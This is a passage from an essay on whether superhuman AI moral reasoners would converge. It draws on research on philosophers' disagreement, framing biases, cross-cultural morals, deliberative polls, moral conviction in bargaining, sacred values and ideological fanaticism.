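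The authors propose four design principles. AI systems should have enough information about their situation to know which norms apply, and communities should be able to adapt the systems they use. The systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over them, so that no single center controls everything. Many specialized systems could still share one base model, whose provider would maintain basic safeguards. The systems would then behave differently from place to place, but all of them could inherit its faults.

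This approach seems sensible even for someone who expects moral convergence. Courts and borders will help keep the peace until superhuman reasoners agree, and will be essential if they never do. The approach depends, however, on no agent becoming strong enough to ignore these institutions, because an agent that could defeat all the others together would have no obvious reason to obey a court. Leibo and colleagues recognize this and regard concentrated power as the main danger, whether humans or AI systems hold it. They propose that societies build decentralized feedback systems that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but they don't explain in detail how.

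Their rejection of convergence also goes further than peace requires. They think norms about evidence depend on culture, as moral norms do, so they do not assume people will converge even on what we ordinarily call facts. They still accept that better information can resolve some disputes. H and W would need at least that much agreement, because they could not enforce a border without a shared way to find out who had crossed it.

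### When everyone makes the same mistake

If all powerful agents shared one moral view, the world would avoid most of these dangers. Bystanders would choose the same side, and nobody would fight a holy war. But the shared view might be wrong. Thrasher and Vallier point out that scientists have abandoned or greatly revised nearly all past theories, including some they once held with great confidence. Political theories have a similar record. Many nineteenth-century British liberals considered themselves humane while defending imperialism, and today's liberals find their views very unappealing. Rawls also saw a political danger, since he thought only the oppressive use of state power could keep a free society committed to a single doctrine.

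Moral diversity does not automatically reduce the expected loss from moral error. Suppose every moral view has a 20% chance of being right, and resources spent on a wrong view produce nothing of value. If all agents share one view, the future achieves 20% of its possible value on average. If five groups hold five independent views and each controls a fifth of the resources, the average is still 20%. If conflict between the groups destroys a tenth of all resources, the average falls to 18%, slightly worse than with a shared view.

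The five groups are much less likely to lose everything, because the chance that all five views are wrong is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, compared with 80% for a single view. This makes a large difference if agents can trade or learn. If a group with the right view could trade for nearly all the resources that matter to it, as the bodhisattvas do, the expected value would be about 67% before the losses from conflict and 60% after them. If the groups instead learned from one another, raising each one's chance of being right from 20% to a little over 22% would make up for the losses from conflict.

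These gains disappear if all five groups make the same error. Five copies of one model that started with the same mistaken intuition would have an 80% chance of all being wrong, the same as a single agent. Five companies might do little better if they trained their models on the same texts or adopted the same ethical theory.

A settlement designed to manage disagreement may contain an error that all its parties share. Suppose all powerful agents accept a limiting principle that protects only those able to sign the constitution. H, W and every other signatory would respect one another's borders, and each could do as it liked with any being that had not signed. If one agent crossed a border to rescue mistreated animals, all 50 bystanders would side against it.

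## Surveys and deliberation studies: how people's moral disagreement responds to reasoning

Researchers can compare trained people with untrained people, and the same people before and after they learn more or talk to each other. They can't observe ideal reasoners, but if information, skill and discussion steadily reduced moral disagreement among humans, that would be some reason to expect better reasoners to agree. The results are mixed, and some apparent agreement depends on errors that people share.

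### Explaining a disagreement away

Surveys can show that people disagree about a moral question, but not whether their disagreement is fundamental. *How to Argue about Disagreement* (John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, 2008) describes a way to test this. Someone who expects ideal reasoners to agree can offer a *defusing explanation*, which traces a dispute to something other than a difference in basic moral outlook. The parties may disagree about non-moral facts or rely on different background theories, such as religious ones, or one of them may have a personal stake or be reasoning badly. A dispute that can be explained in this way is little evidence of what ideal reasoners would think, but one that can't may be fundamental.

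Their best-known example concerns honor in the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to a crime. In one version, he had killed a man who had an affair with his fiancée and taunted him about it. Employers in the South and West answered this letter more sympathetically than employers in the North, but the regions hardly differed when the crime was theft. The employers who read about the killing all had the same facts, and none stood to gain from excusing it. Doris and Plakias conclude that this disagreement is hard to explain away.

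A defender of convergence could reply that the employers held different beliefs about what happens to a man who lets an insult pass. The test can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of, so it can't conclusively prove that a disagreement is fundamental, though it can show that one isn't. Agreement needs the same scrutiny, because people who share a mistake or an interest may agree for reasons that would not survive better reasoning.

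### What professional philosophers disagree about

Professional philosophers should be less prone than most people to simple errors about ethics. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a late-2020 survey completed by 1,785 philosophers, 23% of the 7,685 invited. Those invited came from around the world, but nearly all had published in English or worked in English-speaking countries. The table shows the share of respondents who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Some chose more than one answer or gave their own.

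| Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Moral realism | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Moral motivation | Internalism 41%, externalism 39% |
| What makes a life go well | A list of objective goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, pleasant experience 13% |
| Environmental ethics | Not centered on humans 51%, centered on humans 42% |
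| Eating animals | Meat is permissible 48%, only products such as milk 27%, neither 18% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75%, permissible 18% |
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% |

Virtue ethics starts from good character, deontology from duties and prohibitions, and consequentialism from results. Among respondents who chose exactly one of these, two picked at random would agree about 34% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected if the three views were equally common. Most respondents think there are moral facts, but they are almost evenly divided over which theory describes them. They are also divided about whether moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them, and much of the earlier argument about H and W depended on that question.

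The philosophers surveyed agree more about some practical questions, such as abortion and capital punishment. This could mean that people with different theories tend to reach the same verdicts, as Parfit hoped. But it could also reflect shared politics, since political allegiance predicts people's views on both issues and more of the respondents favored socialism (53%) than capitalism (30%). They disagree widely about eating animals, an issue less tied to politics. Specialists in normative ethics have presumably thought more about that question, but they are similarly divided, with 49% favoring vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45% of all respondents.

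Eleven more years of work brought philosophers little closer to agreement. Bourget and Chalmers measured how much support for each view had changed, relative to its rivals, since their first survey in 2009. Among people who answered both times, most views moved by less than 2 percentage points. Virtue ethics gained 4.4 points and consequentialism lost 4.0. Bourget and Chalmers take the small changes to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But net figures can hide individual changes, because a hundred philosophers who abandoned consequentialism would cancel out a hundred who adopted it.

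Philosophy departments also changed in ways that individual philosophers did not, partly because younger staff held different views. A profession can therefore move toward consensus without anyone changing their mind, and so could a series of AI systems as new models replace old ones.

More encouragingly, philosophers seem to divide differently on each question instead of forming two hostile blocs. Even the ten answers that best predicted a respondent's other views accounted for only about 12% of the variation in them. The previous section suggested that a society is safer when its members divide in this way.

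The respondents may not represent the whole profession. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to take part, though correcting for gender and specialty changed few results by more than 3 points. About 80% described themselves as analytic philosophers, and most of the questions came from that tradition. This makes it hard to attribute their disagreement to a lack of shared concepts, and their shared education may explain some of their agreement. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat majority opinion as a guide to truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

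### Order and wording

Philosophers might disagree because irrelevant factors influence their judgments. When experiments found such influences in ordinary people, some philosophers replied that trained judgment would be steadier. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* recounts tests of this "expertise defense." In one of the first, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'.

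Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether expertise helps under more favorable conditions. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two of three cases in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody else dies. In Switch, a lever diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path, and in Drop, a lever drops a person into its path through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The table shows how many gave both cases the same rating.

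| Cases and participants | Switch shown first | Switch shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, professors who specialize in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

People judged flipping the switch more harshly if they had just condemned pushing the hiker, but the order of the cases affected judgments of pushing much less. The effect was about as large among philosophers as among everyone else, and it was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases or said their opinions were already stable. It seemed larger among the 99 ethics specialists than among other philosophers, but with so few specialists the difference could be due to chance.

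Half the participants were told to consider other versions of the case and arguments on both sides, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. This result counts against the idea that a brief pause removes the bias, though it does not show what a year of thought would do.

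Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One program would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise would save nobody. Another version described a nuclear accident with different numbers. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but only 32% did when they described how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. The difference could be reasonable if participants took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem participants saw, and it did not.

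Errors in judging cases can also affect which principles people endorse. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw the cases in one order endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other order. The later study did not reproduce this result (the figures were 59% and 62%), but it found that philosophers who had read Push were less likely than those who had read Drop to say that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them at a distance (22% against 32%).

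Philosophers have shown other biases too. Tobia et al. found that philosophers judged a case differently when it described them rather than somebody else. The effect was about as large as in other people, but in the opposite direction. Yet philosophers do unusually well on short mathematical problems whose intuitive answer is wrong, so skill at catching one kind of mistake may do little to prevent another.

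These experiments support a defusing explanation for some moral disagreement. Two philosophers may disagree about Switch only because they saw the cases in different orders. But the studies do not show that philosophers would agree if order had no influence. Someone would have to decide which order leads to the better judgment, or how to combine the two. Changing a judgment to keep it consistent with an earlier one is also something coherence normally requires. If H and W both adjust each new judgment to fit their previous ones, they could become perfectly coherent and still disagree because they started with different cases.

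### Does skill widen disagreement?

Skill at reasoning could even increase disagreement if people used it mainly to defend what they already believed. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested this on 1,111 American adults in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They measured how well each person reasoned with numbers, then showed them the results of an invented experiment. Some saw these figures for a skin cream.

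| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream appears to do harm, because 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. It can look effective because 223 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime fell in cities that banned concealed handguns. For each topic, half the participants saw the column labels reversed, which also reversed the correct answer.

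People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin cream data more accurately, whatever their politics. With the gun control data, their skill helped much more when the correct answer suited their political side. The gap between liberals and conservatives was therefore widest among the most skilled. Kahan and colleagues inferred that people accept a first impression they like, but when they dislike it, those with the skill examine the data closely enough to find the error.

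Later work makes this doubtful. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported in *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* that numerical skill neither widened nor closed the political gap. The original result also has a more charitable explanation, since someone who already has evidence about gun laws may reasonably distrust a table that contradicts it.

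Either way, the participants were judging what some numbers showed. H and W could make the same mistake about whether animals in their region lead miserable lives if each scrutinized only the evidence against its own view. A much more skilled agent with the same habit would be better at defending whatever it first believed. The remedy would be to scrutinize the evidence on both sides equally, which is a separate ability from being good at finding flaws in evidence.

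### Common ground in 60 societies

Studies of disagreement tend to focus on questions that divide people. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for common ground in anthropologists' writings on 60 societies chosen to represent the range of human cultures. They theorize that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and therefore expect people everywhere to approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others possess.

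The researchers went through 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 instances in which a society judged one of these behaviors good or bad, and 961 of those judgments were favorable. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, some of whom admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one, though seven other passages showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

Of the seven, respect for property appeared in 90% of the societies and helping kin in 78%, but dividing disputed resources (fairness) in only 15%. Curry and colleagues think this is partly due to how they defined the categories. There are many ways to help kin but only one way to divide a resource to prevent a dispute, and they did not count ordinary sharing as fairness. Coders also had trouble identifying fairness, and at first they often disagreed about which passages contained it. So the evidence of universality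 is weakest for the principle that H and W most need, a rule for dividing what they both want.

The study could detect only whether a society approved of a behavior, so it provides little evidence about what people do when two approved behaviors conflict. Two societies could approve of all seven behaviors and still disagree about nearly every hard case. The researchers had the impression that societies ranked the seven differently. Some put family before the group, and others did the reverse. Some demanded revenge where others put group harmony above it.

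Some shared morals also make fighting more likely. Two groups that both praise loyalty and courage in battle agree about ethics, but each wants its own side to win. Curry and colleagues cite earlier research on 168 societies, which found that 90 considered it legitimate for a kin group to take revenge and 38 considered it a moral duty.

In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that morality covers more than cooperation. People everywhere care how others treat the dead, and no society is morally indifferent to sex. He also mentions utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has any special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. These people reasoned their way to rejecting nearly universal values, which suggests that further reflection can undo agreement as well as create it.

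There is also some evidence that people agree about wrongs. An earlier survey, listed in Curry and colleagues' supplement, found that people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on how serious various offenses were and how severely to punish them.

### Are the world's values becoming more alike?

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, used it to compare 65 societies. They found that economic development tends to accompany a move toward tolerance, trust and political participation. They also found that a society's religious history continues to affect its values, so historically Protestant, Orthodox, Islamic and Confucian societies remain distinct even as they grow richer.

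More recent data suggest that countries' values have moved apart. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analyzed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Values diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest, but neighboring countries became more alike.

Even a clear worldwide trend toward tolerance would be weak evidence about reasoning. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar income per person tend to have similar values, as one would expect if economic conditions shape values. Such a trend could also occur if, as Forethought suggests, liberal values spread by historical luck or because they suited industrial economies. The survey usually questions different people each time, so it cannot show whether anybody changed their mind, let alone because of an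 argument. The divergence is equally poor evidence that good reasoners would disagree, because different histories and unequal growth could have caused it.

### What discussion changes

*Deliberative Polls* test the effects of discussion more directly. The organizers interview a random sample of the public about a policy question and send them balanced briefing material. The participants then spend a weekend talking in small groups and questioning experts who disagree with each other. Moderators try not to steer anyone toward a particular option or toward consensus. At the end, the organizers interview the participants again.

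List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) used data from these polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* to compare two kinds of agreement, which List had distinguished earlier in *Two Concepts of Agreement*. People agree *substantively* if they choose the same option. They have *meta-agreement* if they see the choice in the same terms, even if they choose differently. In an example about energy, people come to see coal, natural gas and wind power as points on a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. They may want different points, but each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*.

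Single-peaked preferences prevent a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Suppose H, W and a third agent, M, vote on whether to fill a whole region with minds, fill half of it, or leave it wild. W most wants the region left wild, but would rather fill all of it with happy minds than half, because W believes that half a wilderness would soon die and that half of the region would be wasted.

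| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Fill all | Fill half | Leave wild |
| M | Fill half | Leave wild | Fill all |
| W | Leave wild | Fill all | Fill half |

By two votes to one, the agents prefer filling all of it to filling half, filling half to leaving it wild, and leaving it wild to filling all of it. Whichever option they adopt, a majority prefers another. If M then shows W that half the wilderness would survive, W ranks filling half second and filling all of it last. Every agent's favorite stays the same, but filling half now beats both alternatives. The agents reach a stable compromise because W corrected a belief about ecology, without anyone changing their mind about what matters.

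Real groups rarely have perfectly single-peaked preferences, so List and colleagues measured the largest fraction of participants whose rankings fit a single line. With three options and no ties, this fraction is always at least two thirds. For H, M and W, it was two thirds at first and rose to 1 when W changed its second choice. They also simulated a million sets of rankings of three options and found that the higher the fraction, the more likely one option was to beat every other in a majority vote.

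In the polls, the fraction tended to rise after the weekend. It rose more on issues the public had thought about less, and among participants who knew more at the end. Talking and learning made people's disagreement more orderly but did not generally increase substantive agreement.

The improvement does not prove that participants understood the issue better, because, as List and colleagues note, people could also become single-peaked by copying the rankings of politicians they identify with. But the effect was larger among those who ended up knowing more, which suggests that learning was at least part of the cause. The polls also had neutral moderators and balanced materials, and participants were not bound by any bargain they made. They mostly discussed public policy, on which many of them would accept a middle course. If W thought any development of the wilderness was a grave wrong, W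 and H could place the options on the same line and see how far apart they were, but W might still find the middle unacceptable.

With only two voters, there is also no median voter to decide between them. H and W would need M, or many agents like M, and would need to accept the result of a vote.

### Reasoners without human biases or a shared nature

Superhuman reasoners free of human biases might still disagree as much as people do, or more, because a shared bias can produce agreement. In the disease problem, most philosophers who read the same wording first made the same choice, because the wording pushed them all in the same direction. Participants were more evenly divided on their second problem, after they had also seen the opposite wording. Reasoners that no wording could influence might also be evenly divided.

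Removing a bias can thus either increase or reduce disagreement. Correcting a bias that pushes everyone toward the same view exposes any differences it concealed, while better reasoning might reduce disagreement caused by biases that push people in different directions, such as loyalty to rival political parties. Humans have both kinds of bias, and no study has measured which has the greater effect on their moral views.

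The absence of a shared nature is just as hard to assess. Bloom thinks much of sexual morality comes from disgust that evolved for other purposes, and a reasoner without that disgust would have no reason to arrive at the same rules. The seven cooperative morals may be more widespread, because Curry and colleagues derive them from problems that any agents could face when they live together and can gain from cooperation. But the solutions depend on the agents' circumstances. An agent that keeps backup copies of itself risks little in battle and would have less reason to admire courage. An agent with thousands of copies might treat them as kin. An agent much stronger than its neighbors could take their possessions without needing a rule about property, and fairness as the theory describes it would not restrain that agent, because the theory predicts equal shares only between equally powerful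 parties.

Human studies are more useful against the claim that intelligence, training or goodwill is enough to produce agreement, because they include intelligent, trained and well-meaning people who still disagree. They cannot show that much greater ability would also fail to produce agreement. The longest of these studies followed the same philosophers for eleven years, during which they also spent time teaching and raising families.

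Researchers also cannot make a philosopher forget a dilemma and read it again in a different order, so they have to compare groups of people who differ in many other ways. With H, they could instead give two identical copies the same cases in opposite orders and see whether the copies ended up with the same morality.

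## Experiments and conflict records: how moral conviction affects human bargaining

People often have to bargain with opponents whose moral views they will never share. Psychologists have measured how moral conviction affects this kind of bargaining, and political scientists have studied how wars over sacred causes end. Conviction usually makes compromise harder, but only some of the reasons would apply to H and W.

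### Moral conviction and people who disagree

The psychologist Linda Skitka uses *moral conviction* to mean an attitude that a person experiences as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. Researchers measure it by asking people how closely their feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs, typically on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). One person may hold a view on abortion as a moral conviction, while another holds the same view because it suits them or because their church teaches it.

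Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis (2005) ran four studies to test whether moral conviction differs from merely feeling strongly. They asked people about abortion, capital punishment, marijuana and nuclear power. Those with stronger moral convictions wanted more social distance from people who disagreed with them, even after controlling for other measures of attitude strength, such as extremity and importance. Participants also sat farther from a person whose view on abortion violated their moral conviction.

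According to the research plan on Grantome, small groups of college students in the last study had to agree on a fair procedure for deciding an issue. The groups were tenser and less cooperative when members saw the issue as moral and disagreed about it. Groups whose members were all on the same side also had more trouble agreeing on a procedure when the issue was moral, which hostility to opponents in the room can't explain. Perhaps people who are sure of the right answer see little merit in a procedure that might produce the wrong one.

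*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews later experiments that fit this explanation. In one, participants read about a criminal defendant who died either at the hands of vigilantes before his trial or by execution after a fair trial. Those sure of his guilt thought his death equally fair either way, and those sure of his innocence thought it equally unfair. The trial made a difference only to participants who didn't know whether he was guilty. In another experiment, people who had read about a legal decision that violated their moral convictions were more likely to steal the pen the researchers had lent them. If H and W reasoned this way, neither would accept a court's ruling just because the court was impartial.

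Researchers can't assign people convictions at random, so these studies don't show that moral conviction by itself causes intolerance. Some of the link between the two may also come from a quick reaction that people can restrain. Skitka and colleagues cite a study in which the link was weaker when people were mindful and stronger when they were mentally busy.

### Obstinate bargainers

Economists often study bargaining with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*, Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020) noted that such research had overlooked how much people differ in which issues they consider moral. They adapted several economic games so that players bargained over political issues. Players who held their position as a moral conviction bargained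 more aggressively and compromised less when they thought the other player disagreed with them.

Even a calm agent could commit itself to a high demand to get a better share, so aggressive bargaining isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiments link moral conviction to obstinacy, but we can't tell from that link alone whether the players were angry, felt bound by a principle or wanted a better deal.

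The researchers also found that liberals and conservatives differ substantially in how strongly they moralize particular issues. These differences could make some deals easier. If one side moralizes abortion and the other moralizes gun laws, each might give way on the issue it sees as merely practical.

A related study by Ryan, reported in Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*, suggests that moral conviction can outweigh self-interest. The best predictors of unwillingness to compromise were how extreme a person's position was and whether they saw the issue as one of right and wrong. The issue's importance to them and its effect on them personally mattered less. People who moralized an issue gave up material gains and punished politicians who compromised, including on economic issues. *The shutdown took so long to end because it became a moral issue* (Ryan, Delton and DeScioli,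 2019) adds that politicians refuse to compromise partly because they fear the citizens who judge them. A negotiator with no moral convictions can therefore still refuse to compromise because the people they represent have them.

### Paying for peace

Some moral commitments are stronger than those in the ultimatum game experiments. A *sacred value* is one that people treat as infinitely or transcendently important and refuse to compare with or trade for other goods. Sacred values can be secular. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, notes that people also treat flags and national holidays as sacred.

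In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond to offers to compromise such values. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed compromise on the issues in question, but the researchers classed only some as *moral absolutists*, who rejected any trade-off on an issue however great the benefit to their people. These made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

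Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal. A third of them, chosen at random, read only the basic deal. Another third read the same deal with a material incentive added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. The table shows one of the two experiments for each group.

| Participants | Basic deal | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their sacred claim to a right of return |
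| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

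Participants who were not absolutists objected less when the deal included a material incentive, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition to the deal. Absolutists reacted this way even when the incentive was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, although they were designed to add nothing of material value. The settlers' basic deal, for example, already kept all the refugees out of Israel. Among refugees, a symbolic concession roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack (odds ratio 0.519). If 40% would have felt joy after reading the basic deal, about 26% would feel it after reading the deal with the concession. Among students, a symbolic concession also roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.518). Among settlers, it cut the odds of strong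 support for violence by three quarters, although its effect on their average support was less certain.

Participants who read about a concession were no more confident that the deal would succeed, which counts against the purely strategic explanation that a painful concession proves the other side is serious about peace. Ginges and colleagues had predicted the effect, reasoning that people want both sides to suffer similar losses, even when the other side's loss brings them no benefit.

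The participants were reacting to imaginary deals, and for some questions they predicted how much support violence would have within their own group. The pattern extends beyond these three populations. Atran, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), reports that offers of money can also backfire on issues that began with no religious content, such as Iran's right to a nuclear capability. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod interviewed leaders in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and surveyed the public. They suggest ways to reframe a dispute so that a sacred value is less of an obstacle. One Hamas spokesman told an interviewer in 2006 that if Israel apologized for 1948, the two sides could discuss the right of return.

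Sacred values didn't rule out every bargain even in this conflict. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to assess 256 possible deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. They were generally more popular than deals for an independent Palestinian state with more territory.

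This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because a group can favor a deal overall while many of its members find it abhorrent. A few of those members may be enough to wreck the deal. In 1995 the Jewish extremist Yigal Amir assassinated Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister, who was pursuing a compromise with the Palestinians.

### Religious demands and sacred places

Researchers can use records of real wars to test whether such attitudes affect how conflicts end. Isak Svensson's *Fighting with Faith* (2007) examined civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003, treating each pairing of a government and a rebel group as a separate case. Pairs in which either side had made explicitly religious demands were significantly less likely to end the fighting through a negotiated settlement. Pairs from different religions were not significantly less likely to do so.

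Svensson attributes this finding to parties coming to see religious demands as indivisible. His data record the demands and the outcomes, but not whether the parties saw the demands as divisible. Governments may also be less willing to negotiate with religious rebels, or these rebels may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. A war that ends without a settlement may end in victory for one side, so the finding doesn't mean that religious wars never stop.

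In *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009), Ron Hassner argues that sacred places are hard to share because believers see each one as a single whole with definite boundaries. Dividing it would destroy what they value, and nothing offered in exchange could replace it. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is the holiest site in Judaism and also holds the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam. At Camp David in 2000, negotiators considered ways to split sovereignty over the Temple Mount, but the talks failed. Hassner criticizes the negotiators for treating a religious problem as an ordinary dispute over land.

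He also describes cases in which religious authorities made a solution possible. After Israel captured the Temple Mount in 1967, its chief rabbis ruled that Jews must not enter, because they might step on the holiest ground while ritually impure. This helped the government leave the site under Muslim administration. In 1979 armed militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, where Islam forbids violence, and Saudi clerics ruled that troops could use force to remove them. In both cases believers still considered the place just as holy, but their own authorities interpreted the rules in a way that suited the government's needs.

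Superhuman moral reasoners might be very good at finding such readings. If W believes a forest must remain whole, it may find that a corridor between two halves preserves everything it values. But a careful reasoner would also quickly reject a reading whose only merit was convenience.

### Fanaticism and strong conviction

Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, examine the most dangerous form of moral certainty. They define *ideological fanaticism* by three characteristics:

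- absolute certainty about facts and morality
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"
- a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence

Each is a matter of degree, and fanaticism is most dangerous when all three are present. A "Bayesian Nazi" would not be absolutely certain and could still change his mind. People who hate their opponents but refuse to use violence are also much less dangerous.

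This definition separates fanaticism from strong moral conviction. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he was open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. Skitka's experiments measured conviction rather than fanaticism. They show that ordinary people with strong convictions tend to keep their distance from opponents and compromise less, which is a much milder problem.

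Althaus and colleagues argue that fanaticism worsens most of the usual causes of war. Fanatics overestimate their chances, as the Islamic State did when it fought a coalition with vastly greater resources. They treat compromise as betrayal, and they tend to establish autocracies, whose leaders may lose little from a war. Others also find their threats easier to believe than their promises. If W thinks H is evil and deserves to suffer, H has good reason to fear W's threats and little reason to trust W to keep a treaty.

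### The historical record and its coding

The essay's best-known claim is that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion and mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions are World War I and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. The ten atrocities account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in the 116 events that killed more than 100,000 people each. The essay's broader analysis of mass violence in the same period attributes 69% of deaths to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical actors.

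These figures depend on debatable judgments. Althaus and colleagues say that they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. They counted fanaticism as a major driver if it seemed to be among the few most important causes, but every atrocity had several causes, including political instability and competition for power. They also split World War II into three entries. Counting it as one would leave eight atrocities, six of them with fanaticism as a major driver. Adding two events to complete the list would bring the count to between six and eight of ten, depending on the events. They think their broader conclusion, that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence, would still hold after such changes.

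Even if every case were coded correctly, the list would show only what share of atrocities involve fanaticism, which doesn't tell us how often fanaticism leads to atrocities. The essay estimates very roughly that 500 million to 1 billion people alive today could count as fanatics, and almost none of them will ever kill anyone.

A more serious objection is that people with confident mainstream views also do enormous harm. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement and intelligence from Western powers that saw themselves as defending freedom. In the nineteenth century, British officials used respectable economic theories to justify doing little about famines in the empire. The essay mentions American support for coups against elected governments and calls factory farming arguably the largest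 moral catastrophe of our time. But its count covers only intentional killing of humans, so it excludes farming and accidental famines.

A defender could say that fanatical anti-communists carried out the Indonesian killings, and that the Western governments involved were violating liberal principles. Liberal democracies also have courts, elections and a free press that can expose such crimes. This is a reasonable defense of liberal institutions, but using it to code cases risks making the result true by definition. If every atrocity by people with mainstream views counts as a lapse into fanaticism, no list of atrocities could show that mainstream views are dangerous.

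This objection matters for H and W because neither resembles a fanatic. A calm agent that follows procedures, hates nobody and is sure its view is reasonable could do a lot of harm, and an observer who looked only for fanaticism would not anticipate it.

### Who wants eternal punishment?

Fanatics may also want their enemies to suffer for its own sake. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how common extreme versions of this wish are, and analyzed answers from the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One item was the statement that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.

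Because many people answered inconsistently, the count includes only participants who agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such a fate. Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

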